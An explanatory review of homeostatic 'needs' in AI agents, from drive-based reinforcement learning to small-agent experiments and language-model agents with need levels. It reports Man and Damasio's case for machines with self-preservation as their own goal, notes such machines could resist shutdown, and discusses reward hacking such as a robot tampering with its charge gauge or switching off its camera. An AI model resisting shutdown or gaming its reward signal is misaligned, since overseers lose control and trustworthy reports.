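In the original theory, the internal levels change only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing for ever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) removed this limitation in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* by letting the levels change continuously, even while the agent is idle. If the level in the example above fell by 5 in every period, the agent's reward would be −25 in the first idle period after reaching the set point and −75 in the second.

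The agent also gets tired and has to rest. It starts without knowing how its body or surroundings will respond to its actions, and it uses neural networks to learn both from experience. It senses only how far each level is from its set point, much as a person feels hungry without knowing their blood sugar.

A learning agent can act before a gap appears, whereas a thermostat reacts only to one that already exists. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. They repeated this daily for eight days, and the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. An agent that minimises its drive learns to do this too, because a small rise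 before the injection prevents a larger fall after it. A delivery robot could similarly learn to charge before a long trip, while its charge is still in the normal range.

Sometimes an agent does best by letting its state get worse for a while. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) give the example of fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature to fight an infection. An agent that minimises its drive over a long period can accept a temporary change like this, but one that always corrects the largest gap cannot.

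The agent also has to judge an outcome before its body has fully responded. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Their model therefore computes the reward from an estimate of how food or water will affect the body, based on its taste and smell. This explains why animals seek saccharin even though it has no calories.

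The same feature is a weakness in a machine, because a robot can compute its drive only from its gauge reading. If it finds a way to raise that reading without charging the battery, it still earns the reward under the formula.

### Needs that change how a system thinks

The drive formula affects an agent's behaviour through what it learns. In Dörner's Psi theory, needs also affect how the agent thinks at each moment. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi, and Ben Goertzel and others built OpenPsi on the same ideas. In these systems, needs determine what the agent pursues, and a need that falls short of its target produces an urge. The urges then adjust "modulators", which are general settings such as how fast the system responds, how much detail it considers and how easily it switches goals.

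Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt OpenPsi to programs that talk. They replace bodily needs with conversational ones: competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity with the user, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent tries to keep each within an acceptable band, so it does not care for the user more and more without limit. The urge for need i is

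uᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

Here t is the target, n is the current level, ω is the importance of the need, and φ is a function that converts the gap between t and n into urgency. Mikeda and Goertzel call n a deficit, but a higher n reduces the urge, so the formula only makes sense if n is the current level. They suggest an S-shaped curve for φ. With one such curve, a gap of 0.2 might produce an urgency of 0.05 and a gap of 0.8 an urgency of 0.95, so the agent would largely ignore small gaps and respond strongly to large ones.

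The urges set six modulators. Arousal, for example, is the sum of all the urges, and it controls how quickly the agent processes information and how ready it is to act. The agent considers more detail when its urges are strong but not urgent. It sets the modulators before it interprets the user's message, so it may interpret the same sentence differently depending on the state of its needs.

The agent then lists possible actions and scores each one using a geometric mean. An action that rates 0.9 on one consideration and 0.1 on another scores 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A strong objection, such as a safety concern, can bring any score close to zero. When the situation is urgent, the agent gives more weight to its most pressing need and less to a slow comparison of all its goals.

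Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate this with two agents. When a distressed student opens a session with a meditation companion, the companion develops large gaps in nurturing, affinity and competence, and it responds with empathy and then a breathing exercise. In other situations it may stay silent. A research assistant with the same architecture receives a vague request for a summary of the literature on sleep and memory. Its largest gap is in reducing uncertainty, so it asks what the user wants before searching.

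These examples are invented. The paper presents a design, which Mikeda and Goertzel say is neither a complete implemented system nor a fully validated theory. They do not compare agents with and without the architecture. They say more about what kinds of action the agent should consider than about how it should come up with them, and they have not finished connecting their scoring rule to the mathematical guarantee meant to keep the agent stable.

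Measuring the need is likely to be a bigger difficulty. A robot can measure its charge with a voltmeter, but a chatbot has to infer from the user's words how well it is meeting its need for nurturing. If it relies on a language model to do this, the model's mistakes will cause it to misjudge how well the need is being met.

An unmet conversational need, such as a need for affiliation, also does no damage to a chatbot, whereas a robot with an empty battery stops. The shortfall changes the chatbot's behaviour only because its designers linked the two. This still fits the behavioural definition of a need, but the comparison with an animal's hunger is weaker.

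### Goals of the machine's own

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want machines for which an unmet need has real consequences. They point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. In living things, feelings reflect the state of the body and help to regulate behaviour. Drawing on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials, Man and Damasio argue that a machine with something like homeostasis might acquire an equivalent of feelings. They suggest that such a machine might, under the right conditions, care about what it does.

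They also expect these machines to work better across a range of environments. In Laurencon and colleagues' summary of the proposal, the robots would learn from their surroundings and their own internal states instead of being prepared by designers for every eventuality. Experimenters can test whether such machines work better, and the claim could be true even if no machine ever cares about anything. Testing whether a machine cares is much harder, since a robot that avoids damage because it cares could behave exactly like one that avoids damage because a formula lowers its reward.

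Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determined the set points and exponents in animals, but engineers choose them in a machine. If engineers gave a robot a set point of 5% charge, it would learn to keep its battery almost empty. Robots with harmful set points would break down more often, but designers would have to build and lose many robots before selection could replace their judgement. Self-preservation is therefore a goal that people give the machine, at least at the start, although the machine may find its own ways of pursuing it.

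### Objectives with an upper limit

Some AI safety researchers favour homeostatic goals because such goals have an upper limit. In the standard example, a system that maximises the number of paperclips always gains from making another one. If the system instead has a set point of 100, the 101st paperclip raises its drive. Once it has 100 and has met its other needs, it has no reason to do more. Having several needs also discourages the system from pursuing one at the expense of the others, because large gaps count for much more than small ones, so it gains most by attending to whatever it has neglected. Supporters expect such a system to do less damage if something goes wrong and to be less inclined to resist being interrupted or shut down.

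This last benefit depends on which needs the system has. A machine that must keep itself running has a reason to resist being switched off, and the better it plans ahead, the better it may be at resisting. The self-preserving machines that Man and Damasio propose could therefore lack one of the main safety advantages that others hope to get from homeostasis.

Capping the goal also doesn't cap the effort a system puts into securing it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief will take all 100 paperclips. If the drive is the square of the gap, the expected drive is 1% of 10,000, or 100. Guards who cut the risk to 0.01% would reduce the expected drive to 1, a gain of 99. That is nearly as large as the reward for replacing ten missing paperclips, and even better guards would add a little more. Critics add that a system restrained only by a dislike of effort could build a second system without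 that restraint to do the guarding.

Supporters reply that guards and walls use resources and interfere with other things the system has to keep in range, so at some point the system would do better to stop adding them. This answer is reasonable if the designers have included the right other needs and given them enough weight. But the safety then comes from the whole list of needs, and a set point alone provides little. Supporters also accept that some goals, such as saving money, have no natural upper limit. For these they propose diminishing returns, so that each gain is worth less than the one before.

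### Whether a simulated need is a real one

Kiefer, who works at Monash University's centre for consciousness studies and the AI company VERSES, concedes in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser. But he denies that a need inside an ordinary computer program is a real motive, whether the program's goal is to maximise something or to regulate it.

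His argument starts from the random fluctuations of matter. Living things channel these fluctuations into action, so an animal's physical state and its desires are inseparable. A digital computer instead suppresses variation by treating each voltage as either a 0 or a 1, and the same program runs identically on another machine. A variable that a programmer names "energy" therefore has no essential connection with the electricity that keeps the computer running. A high or low value is good or bad only because the surrounding code treats it that way.

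Kiefer argues that this lack of real motivation gives us reason to expect reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no mess might learn to switch off its camera. A robot that tampers with its own charge gauge would also be reward hacking.

Kiefer argues that a physical need can prevent this only if the robot's objective already penalizes running out of power. A robot with a false reading will eventually run out, but without that penalty, nothing in its objective discourages this. The drive formula supports him, because a robot whose gauge always shows 60% earns a reward of zero at every step, and so does a robot with a flat battery. The designers would have to protect the gauge or add a separate penalty for stopping.

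The step from reward hacking to a lack of real motives is less convincing. People hack their own rewards too, and Kiefer discusses drugs as an example. He thinks the difference is that people can change what they want, including some of their inborn fears, while a program has a lowest level of control that it can't rationally change. But he also accepts that people may only ever change their goals to serve a goal they already have. If so, people and programs are more alike than his argument allows. His standard for real motivation is also very broad. He accepts that plankton meet it and are "deeply aligned" with human beings in his sense. A developer would therefore learn little about whether a machine is useful or safe from knowing that it meets the standard.

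Kiefer sees an "inherent tension" between limitless scaling and sophisticated agency. Developers can train a model once, run identical copies on thousands of chips, and give every copy whatever one of them has learned. Kiefer believes real agency requires what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which the software cannot outlive the hardware it runs on. Nobody could copy such a system cheaply, so a company that wanted machines with real motives would have to give up much of what makes scaling profitable.

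If Kiefer is right, scaling conflicts with building genuine needs, even at the level of hardware. But his argument is philosophical, with no experiment behind it, and it applies only to genuine needs. A company that finds simulated needs useful can add them to an ordinary program without settling whether the program really wants anything.

### Needs-aware AI is a separate proposal

Kiefer's objection doesn't affect needs-aware AI, because the needs belong to people. Watkins and Human want developers to define and measure what people need, then use these measurements to decide what to build and to check whether it has worked. One definition they mention describes a need as the gap between what people want to accomplish and what they have accomplished. This resembles the gap in the drive formula, except that it belongs to a person.

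The obstacles are also different. Engineers can choose a robot's set points but not people's needs, and researchers in different disciplines have not agreed on what a need is. Everyday language makes this harder to settle, because people often use the word to rule out alternatives, as when "I need coffee" implies that tea will not do. The needs of individuals, organisations and society also often conflict. Companies can learn what customers want from their purchases, but customers may need something else, and some philosophers doubt that people always know their own needs.

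When developers train language models today, an annotator compares two answers and chooses the one they prefer at that moment, which may show what they want more than what they need. A needs-aware developer could instead check a month later whether the answer had helped the person. Such data would take longer to collect and cost more, but the developer could use them to train the same model with the same algorithm. Needs-aware AI would therefore change what developers optimise for, but they could still improve their systems by scaling.

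Watkins and Human write that "the development of new AI systems will not necessarily wait for academic debates" like these, and add that history supports this. This fits their forecast about data and compute. It's also realistic about their own position, since a company can sell a model that gives people what they want without a theory of what they need.

### Training a large model on a drive

Needs inside the machine can also be combined with scaling, because a drive is a way of computing a reward. Yoshida and colleagues explain that a designer can compute the fall in drive and use it as the reward in "a learning algorithm of choice". Most research on homeostatic reinforcement learning has used algorithms that estimate the value of each action, but Yoshida and colleagues add that policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, would also work. Developers commonly use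 these methods to train language models.

For example, a software agent might use tokens as it works and receive more when it completes jobs. Its token budget has a set point of 70% of capacity, and n and m are again 4 and 2. When the budget is at 30%, a long answer that uses ten percentage points raises the drive from 1,600 to 2,500, for a reward of −900. At 70%, the same answer gives a reward of −100. A job that restores 20 points when the budget is at 30% gives a reward of 1,200. The agent could learn to answer briefly and look for jobs when its budget is low, and to take more time when the budget is near its set point.

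The developer would include the current budget in the model's input text and compute the reward with a few lines of code. The model would not have to keep learning after release, because it can respond to changes in the budget even when its parameters are fixed.

The drive would add little to pretraining, because predicting the next word of a recorded text does not use up or restore anything the model needs. A developer would have to introduce needs during reinforcement learning, or in the software that runs the finished model, and use tasks in which the model's actions change its internal levels.

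Needs could also make training harder. The value of an action changes with the agent's internal state, so the agent needs to experience the same situation in many internal states. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the agent also faces a more complicated choice between using what it knows and exploring. For example, an agent that has found water has to keep returning to it while searching for food.

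Needs don't require a different kind of computer, which makes it more plausible that developers will add them to the systems they are already scaling. But this also weakens the theoretical case for replacing scaling with needs. If a need is one more reward function, nothing in the formula explains why a system with needs should require less data or compute than one without them.

Developers who added a drive would still want the agent to do its job, so they would probably combine the drive with an ordinary reward for completing tasks. Keramati and Gutkin examined a similar combination to explain overeating. They gave very tasty food an extra reward that does not depend on hunger, and their simulated agent settled above its set point.

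In the earlier example, suppose each bite raises the level by 5 and carries a bonus of 100. A bite taken at the set point increases drive by 25, so the agent still gains 75. The next bite brings a gain of 25, and a third would bring a loss of 25, so the agent stops at 10 above its set point. With a bigger bonus, it would go further above.

A large reward for finishing tasks could likewise lead the software agent to run its token budget well below the set point. The upper limits that make needs attractive for safety would then depend on how much weight the developer gave the drive. If that weight were small enough, the agent would behave much like those that companies already train.

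## Experiments with small agents that have needs

Most tests of machines with needs have used very small systems, such as a network that sorts pictures of digits or a simulated animal looking for food on a grid. Researchers can run such small systems many times and trace why one version did better than another. But most of these experiments only compare systems with needs against each other, so they can't show whether having needs is an advantage.

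### A network that adjusts its own learning rate

Man and Damasio followed their proposal for self-preserving machines with an experiment, run with Hartmut Neven of Google and described in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a network to sort images into ten classes, using two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The network had two hidden layers, with 80 and 60 units, which makes about 68,000 parameters for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

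The internal variable in this design is the network's learning rate. If the rate is too low, the network is slow to learn anything new, and if it is too high, the network overreacts to each image. The researchers tied the rate to the images, so that the digits 0 to 4 lower it and the digits 5 to 9 raise it. They compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and sometimes drink one or the other to stay suitably alert.

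At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network decides whether to "ingest" the current image. Suppose it classifies the image as a 7, which would raise its learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0055. It trains one copy of itself on the last 100 images at the new rate and another at the old rate, then checks how well each copy classifies those images. If the copy with the new rate does better, the network adopts that rate. Otherwise, it rejects the image and keeps the old rate.

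The researchers wanted to know whether this would help under concept shift, when the correct label for the same input changes over time. Their example is a group of people who responded well to travel advertisements until a pandemic began, and then responded better to advertisements for home furnishings. In the experiment, they swapped the labels of two randomly chosen classes. If they swapped zero and nine, every picture of a 0 then counted as a nine and raised the learning rate instead of lowering it. They varied the number of swaps from none to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500, a swap happened every 100 images.

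The experiment compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed at 0.005 and another whose rate drifted at random, running each version 20 times. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate than it at up to about ten swaps per epoch, or one every 5,000 images. At 500 swaps per epoch, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The results were similar for digits and clothing.

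The homeostatic network did well because it raised its learning rate when labels changed quickly, which helped it replace old labels with new ones. When the researchers alternated calm periods with periods of rapid change, it had the best average accuracy, but its learning rate stayed high after the rapid changes ended, which may have made it less accurate in later calm periods.

The homeostatic network had a real advantage over the ordinary network it was tested against, but that network was a weak baseline. The researchers fixed its learning rate at 0.005 however fast the labels changed. Since the homeostatic network succeeded by raising its rate, an ordinary network that started with a higher rate might have closed much of the gap. The researchers also did not compare it with Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the size of each adjustment automatically. They argue that such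 methods accumulate information from past adjustments, which becomes misleading when labels change. This is a reason to expect Adam to do badly, but the researchers could have tested whether it does.

The two networks didn't use equal compute either. The homeostatic network's two trial copies each trained on as many images as it did, so in total it used about three times as much training as the constant-rate network. With equal compute, the constant-rate network could have trained on each image three times, which might have helped it keep up with the swaps.

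It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the need. In the published pseudocode, the digit that the network identifies only determines whether it tries a higher or a lower learning rate. This is true even when the identification is wrong, so a mistake never has the unexpected effect that drinking beer instead of coffee would have. Most of the benefit seems to come from testing a new rate on recent images. A good control would keep this test but choose between a higher and a lower rate by tossing a coin. The network with the wandering rate doesn't provide that control, because it changed its rate without testing it. If the coin-tossing network did as well, the experiment would support automatic tuning of the learning rate, which developers can do without giving a machine needs. The learning rate also has no set point, so it is a need only in a loose sense.

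The researchers mention two further limits. Both collections contain small, simple images, and the network saw the same images repeatedly, whereas real changes often bring new kinds of input along with new labels. Few practical tasks change as fast as the one on which the homeostatic network did best.

### An agent that has to find moving food

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave an agent a need that resembles an animal's much more closely. The agent has an energy level, x, which changes at each step:

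xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.05 + 0.12 Iₜ

The agent loses 0.05 energy at every step and gains 0.12 when it eats. I is 1 if it has eaten and 0 if it hasn't. The set point is 0, and the agent dies if its energy reaches 1 or −1, so it can die of overeating as well as starvation. If it starts at the set point and finds no food, it lasts 20 steps.

At each step the agent either rests or tries one of three places. Only one of them has food, and a visit there yields food 90% of the time. The food has a 1% chance of moving at every step, so it moves about 20 times in a life of 2,000 steps, the longest the experiment allowed. An agent that picked a place at random every time would eat on 30% of steps, but it would need to eat on about 42% to maintain its energy. An agent that always knew where the food was would have to rest on about half its steps to avoid overeating.

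The drive is the square of the agent's energy level, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. At an energy level of −0.5, eating gives a reward of about 6.5 and not eating gives about −5.3. Yoshida also added a small penalty for every action except resting, to make the agent's behaviour easier to see in the charts.

The experiment was about meta-reinforcement learning, in which training produces a network that can keep adapting after its parameters are fixed, by using a memory of recent events. Earlier researchers had given such networks their last action and last reward as inputs. Yoshida proposed that a homeostatic agent might not need the reward as an input, because it can sense its own energy, and the reward depends on how that energy changes.

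Yoshida trained the agents with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The proposed network had one ordinary layer followed by an LSTM, a type of layer with a memory, but Yoshida doesn't give the size of either. The versions differed in the information they received:

| Information the agent received | Survival in tests |
|---|---|
| Current energy | Failed to survive for long |
| Current energy and last action | Longer |
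| Last four energy readings and last action | Longer still |
| Current energy, last action and last reward | Quickly reached the 2,000-step limit |

These results are averages over 20 runs. An agent that sensed only its energy had no direct record of which place it had just tried, so it struggled to connect a rise in energy with the right place. It survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. An agent that also received its last action as input learned to search for the food after the food had moved, and to rest when it had eaten enough. It did this with fixed parameters, as a released language model would have to.

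Every agent in the table had the same need and the same kind of homeostatic reward, so the experiment measures how much knowing its recent actions helps an agent, not whether having needs helps. The conventional design, which received the reward directly, learned fastest, and Yoshida treats it as an upper limit on performance. The experiment does show that standard methods can train a network to keep an internal variable in range while its surroundings change. Developers would have to do this to add needs to larger models.

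### A robot that asks for a cookie

In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot called Reachy learns to communicate its needs to a person. It needs food, drink and play, which the researchers call hunger, thirst and curiosity. Each starts at its set point of 0.5 and decays with time. Curiosity decays fastest, falling to about 0.18 after eight steps if nobody satisfies it.

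Reachy signals whatever it lacks most by making one of three sounds: "bada", "paba" or "wada". The person then offers it a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. The sounds have no agreed meaning at first. Reachy gets a reward of 1 for the right object and −1 for a wrong one, and learns from these rewards which sound works for each need. It stores what it learns in a table of nine numbers, one for each combination of need and sound. The published rule for updating the table probably contains a misprint, because it multiplies the old number by 5 each time, which would make the numbers grow without limit.

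The researchers recruited 28 people, who each played four versions of the game for 25 rounds. In two versions, Reachy made a different gesture for each need the person satisfied. In the other two, it made a random gesture after a correct answer. Psychologists call the first method differential outcomes training and have found that it helps people learn.

Distinct gestures helped here too. In the last eight rounds, the average reward was about 0.39 with distinct gestures and 0.21 with random ones, so people chose the right object about 69% and 61% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The researchers also varied whether Reachy always used the sound it rated highest or tried a random one 10% of the time, and found no significant difference in those rounds. Some participants pressed the wrong keys or couldn't tell "bada" from "paba". Eleven comments described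 the task as confusing and eight as fun.

These results concern how people learn from a robot's gestures, and every version of the robot had the same needs. A robot without needs could probably have produced much the same game by asking for objects at random. The size of a need affected only which object Reachy asked for, and the reward for the right object was the same however large the need was. Heikkinen and colleagues hope to use such robots in education and therapy, where a robot that asks for help might keep people engaged. If that works, it would be another specialized use of needs, alongside games and robot pets.

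### Competing needs in Mark Solms's agents

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, studies whether a machine can feel by building agents that have needs. In *Mark Solms* (2025), an interview with the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), he described a virtual agent with three needs that searches a grid for resources as the seasons change. It isn't based on a language model, and he said it was less intelligent than a zebrafish. He expected it to pass some of the main tests for feeling within three to five years.

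Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, discuss a test for feelings. Zebrafish return to places where they have received cocaine, although the drug doesn't feed them, and many scientists take this as evidence that the fish have feelings. The researchers predict that their agent would similarly return to a place whose signals used to mean that it could satisfy a need, but they report no trial of this. They also doubt that passing the test would settle much, because a machine with a faulty food sensor could pass without any feelings. They would rather judge the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

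The group's performance data come from two other papers. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (August 2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues tested agents on a six-by-six grid with two food sources and two water sources. An agent dies if its hunger or thirst gets too severe. It also has a need to breathe, which gets worse while it stands in water but can't kill it.

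The agents use active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience. Each agent keeps probabilities about the state of its body and surroundings, and chooses plans that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. It considers every plan up to three steps ahead. It stores these probabilities in tables, so there is no deep neural network to enlarge.

The agents sense their needs imperfectly. In the baseline, the signal for each need is correct 65% of the time. The "attentive" agent has the same total accuracy but directs more of it to the need it estimates is most urgent, so that signal is correct 90% of the time and the others about 57%. A fourth signal carries no information about any need and serves as a control.

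The attentive agent survived to the end of a 60-step trial 41.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the baseline. These averages cover 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 trials on each. An agent that directed its accuracy to the least urgent need did worse than the baseline, so the benefit depended on which need received the accuracy. Even a planner that knew how the environment worked survived only about 66% of the time. On the layouts with the most distant food and water, none of the three learning agents survived.

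The attentive agent's advantage depended on the situation. On easy layouts, an agent that always concentrated on hunger did just as well. The attentive agent's flexibility helped when hunger and thirst took turns being the more urgent need, and it beat the hunger-only agent by 23.5 percentage points in that setting. When food could turn to poison, its lead over the baseline shrank from 34 points at the lowest rate of change to 4 at the highest.

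One result suggests that the planner has a flaw. When the researchers raised the accuracy of all the signals far enough, survival fell, although better information should help a good planner. They think the baseline agent commits too strongly to one plan, and that selective attention helps prevent this. Part of the attentive agent's advantage may therefore come from correcting a weakness that another planner wouldn't have.

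The second experiment comes closer to testing the drive formula's central idea, that hunger makes food more valuable. In October, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues made lack of oxygen lethal and lengthened the trials to 120 steps (*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, 2026). This time the baseline agent's preferences for food and water stayed the same however hungry or thirsty it was. The researchers compared it with agents that had selective attention, preferences that changed with their needs, or both.

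| Agent | Average share of the trial survived |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, even attention | 56% |
| Changing preferences, even attention | 67% |
| Fixed preferences, selective attention | 83% |
| Changing preferences, selective attention | 94% |

The gain from changing preferences alone was uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 27. On the original 11 layouts, the changed preferences seemed to help where the baseline did poorly and to do harm where it did well. The researchers therefore predicted that the changes would help on other difficult layouts, fixed their analysis in advance, and tested 72 new layouts. The prediction failed, with a loss of 0.8 points on the 24 difficult layouts and an interval that included zero.

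Changing preferences raised survival by an average of 8 points across all 72 layouts, with the largest gain on the easiest ones. This is modest but fairly good evidence that valuing food according to hunger can help an agent survive. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the agent's changing preferences covered food and water but not oxygen.

The agents with changing preferences also experienced a narrower range of bodily states, so they learned less about the states they rarely entered.

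All the agents in both experiments, including the baselines, had to meet the same needs to survive. So neither experiment shows that an agent with needs is better at anything other than staying alive. The August paper does not claim that its results would extend to embodied intelligence more broadly. Conscium, a company that Solms advises, helped fund both experiments.

### The missing test at matched compute

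The most important details for judging what these experiments show about scaling are how the researchers prepared the weaker system, how much compute each system used, and whether the difference between the two systems persisted in larger models.

| Experiment | Compared with a system without needs? | Was the baseline equally tuned? | Was compute matched? | More than one model size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
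| *Need is All You Need* | Yes | No, its learning rate was fixed | No, the homeostatic network did about three times the training | No |
| Yoshida | No | No separate tuning reported | Roughly, by number of training steps | No |
| Heikkinen and colleagues | No | Not relevant, because the study compared ways of teaching people | Not relevant | No |
| Grimbly and colleagues, August | No | Largely, with the same planner and total signal accuracy | Roughly | No |
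| Grimbly and colleagues, October | No | Largely, with the same planner and settings | Roughly | No |

The experiment that most clearly compares agents with a need to agents without one is therefore also the least fair. The fairest experiments compare agents that all have needs.

The researchers had little reason to fill this gap, because most of them were asking other questions. Yoshida was modelling how animals learn, Heikkinen's team was studying how people and robots learn from each other, and Solms's group is interested in consciousness. So the missing evidence doesn't suggest that someone scaled up a homeostatic agent and failed.

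The concept-shift experiment would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could test several constant learning rates for the ordinary network, use the best one for each speed of change, and add a version trained with Adam. They could also give the ordinary network as much extra compute as the homeostatic network uses for its trial copies. They could then repeat the comparison with networks ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large. The largest would have about 68 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, so cost should not be an obstacle.

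If the homeostatic network's lead disappeared once the ordinary network had a suitable learning rate, the need would have been useful only for finding that rate. If the lead remained after fair tuning but shrank as the networks grew, needs might be useful mainly in small devices that have to adapt quickly. If the lead held steady or widened, developers of large models would have a reason to try the idea, at least for tasks in which the right answer keeps changing. Showing that needs help on tasks where the right answer stays the same would still take a separate experiment, since the ordinary network did better on those.

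## Experiments that add needs to large language models

Researchers can give a large language model needs without retraining it. Ordinary software tracks how well each need is satisfied and writes this into the model's prompt, and the model then chooses what to do. This lets a small research group test needs in a model with about a million times as many parameters as the digit-sorting network in *Need is All You Need*.

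### Need levels in the prompt

An early example, *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), gave simulated characters levels of hunger, health and energy that affected their daily plans and conversations.

*Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (Yan, Piao and colleagues, 2025) describes the construction in more detail. Each need has a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for more pressing needs. At every step, the software adds the need's natural increase and subtracts whatever the agent's last action satisfied. If hunger is at 0.6, rises by 0.1, and the agent has just eaten a meal that reduces hunger by 0.5, the new level is 0.2. The need for company doesn't rise as regularly, so the language model estimates how recent events have changed it.

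The software then passes the active need to the model. The model proposes actions, such as cooking dinner or ordering food, and scores each one for how much the agent would like it, whether other people would approve, and how easy it would be. The agent carries out the action with the highest score.

To test the needs component, Yan and colleagues removed it and compared both versions of the agent with the recorded movements of 159 people in Beijing over a week. Removing needs raised the agent's error in how widely people travel from 0.023 to 0.371, and its error in how many places they visit each day from 0.038 to 0.433. This is fairly direct evidence that needs can improve an agent built on a large model, because the rest of the design stayed the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that removing a component makes errors 1.5 to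 3.2 times as large, but by these figures the errors became 11 to 16 times as large.

Act2Loc, an older program designed to generate realistic movements, did almost as well on the same two measures, with errors of 0.024 and 0.042. The agent with needs clearly outperformed Act2Loc only in reproducing the intentions behind the trips.

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Yiding Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent (D2A), which has eleven needs. Each need's level decays with time, and at each step the software puts the levels into words for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers compared D2A's simulated days with those of three other agents: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting; BabyAGI, which works through a task list; and LLMob, which simulates people's daily movements. They report that D2A's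 activities were significantly more rational than the other agents'.

The other agents' prompts did not include need levels. D2A may have done better because its prompt mentioned that people get hungry and tired, rather than because the levels rose and fell. A fairer test would have given every agent a description of human needs, but only D2A the changing levels.

Both experiments also reward agents for behaving like people. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) places D2A in a line of research on simulating human behaviour, with uses in psychology, sociology and virtual reality. People have needs, so adding needs unsurprisingly improves a simulation of people. An agent that writes software or answers legal questions may gain nothing from having needs.

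### A household agent with seven values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, argue that simple homeostatic signals, such as a drive to reduce hunger, are not enough for an agent that has to decide for itself what to do. They say these signals are mostly reactive and can't settle conflicts between long-term aims such as achievement and pleasure.

This criticism is reasonable for an agent that only attends to its most pressing need, but it is weaker against homeostatic reinforcement learning. An agent that learns to keep its drive low over time can eat before it is hungry, and the drive formula already weighs needs against each other. Designers can also include needs unrelated to the body, such as competence and affiliation in the conversational OpenPsi design.

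Zhang and colleagues' agent, ValuePlanner, has seven values adapted from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. They cover eating and rest, a tidy and secure home, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment. Each simulated person has a fixed set of weights for these values. Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 units of stewardship and studying adds 2 units of achievement. Someone who weights stewardship at 0.1 and achievement at 0.6 gains 0.5 from cleaning and 1.2 from studying, and so studies first. With the weights reversed, they would gain 3.0 from cleaning and 0.2 from studying, and so clean first.

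These values have no set points. The agent tries to maximize their weighted total, although repeating similar actions earns less each time. The values supplement bodily needs rather than replace them. ValuePlanner still has energy and fullness levels, and an ambitious character who starts the day exhausted sleeps before pursuing achievement.

A language model proposes a list of subgoals, then criticises and revises the list in response to a second prompt. A conventional planning program then works out the individual steps and rejects any subgoal that is impossible in the simulated home. Zhang and colleagues tested five characters without giving them any task. Each character started once rested and fed, and once exhausted and hungry. A language model scored how much weighted value each agent gained.

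| Agent | Value gained |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 ± 3.03 |
| Reflexion, which revises its plans after written feedback | 11.48 ± 5.09 |
| Plan-and-Solve, which makes one plan and follows it | 11.80 ± 5.69 |
| D2A | 11.91 ± 4.88 |
| ValuePlanner without criticism | 12.42 ± 4.71 |
| ValuePlanner with two rounds of criticism | 14.61 ± 6.90 |
| ValuePlanner with four rounds of criticism | 17.08 ± 7.15 |

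Every agent in this experiment received the same descriptions of the seven values, which makes the comparison fairer than the original test of D2A. D2A's advantage over agents that simply make a plan almost disappears, but it still beats ReAct by a wide margin. This is weak evidence that some of D2A's earlier lead came from extra information in its prompt, although the home, the scoring and the list of motives also differed between the two tests.

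The experiment doesn't support the claim that needs are insufficient, because D2A received the seven values too, so no agent in the table relied on bodily needs alone. About nine-tenths of ValuePlanner's lead over D2A comes from the rounds of criticism, since the version without them scored only 0.51 more than D2A. Each round makes the model do more computation before it acts, so much of the improvement may come from scaling inference compute. Giving D2A the same four rounds would show how much the rest of the design adds.

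The scoring also favours ValuePlanner, which is instructed in the criticism to maximise the same weighted total that the evaluator measures. Zhang and colleagues asked 13 people to compare pairs of simulated days, and their judgements correlated strongly with the evaluator's, so the scores reflect differences that people can see. But the scores are noisy, since removing a component that revises the plan after each subgoal raised the score from 17.08 to 18.30.

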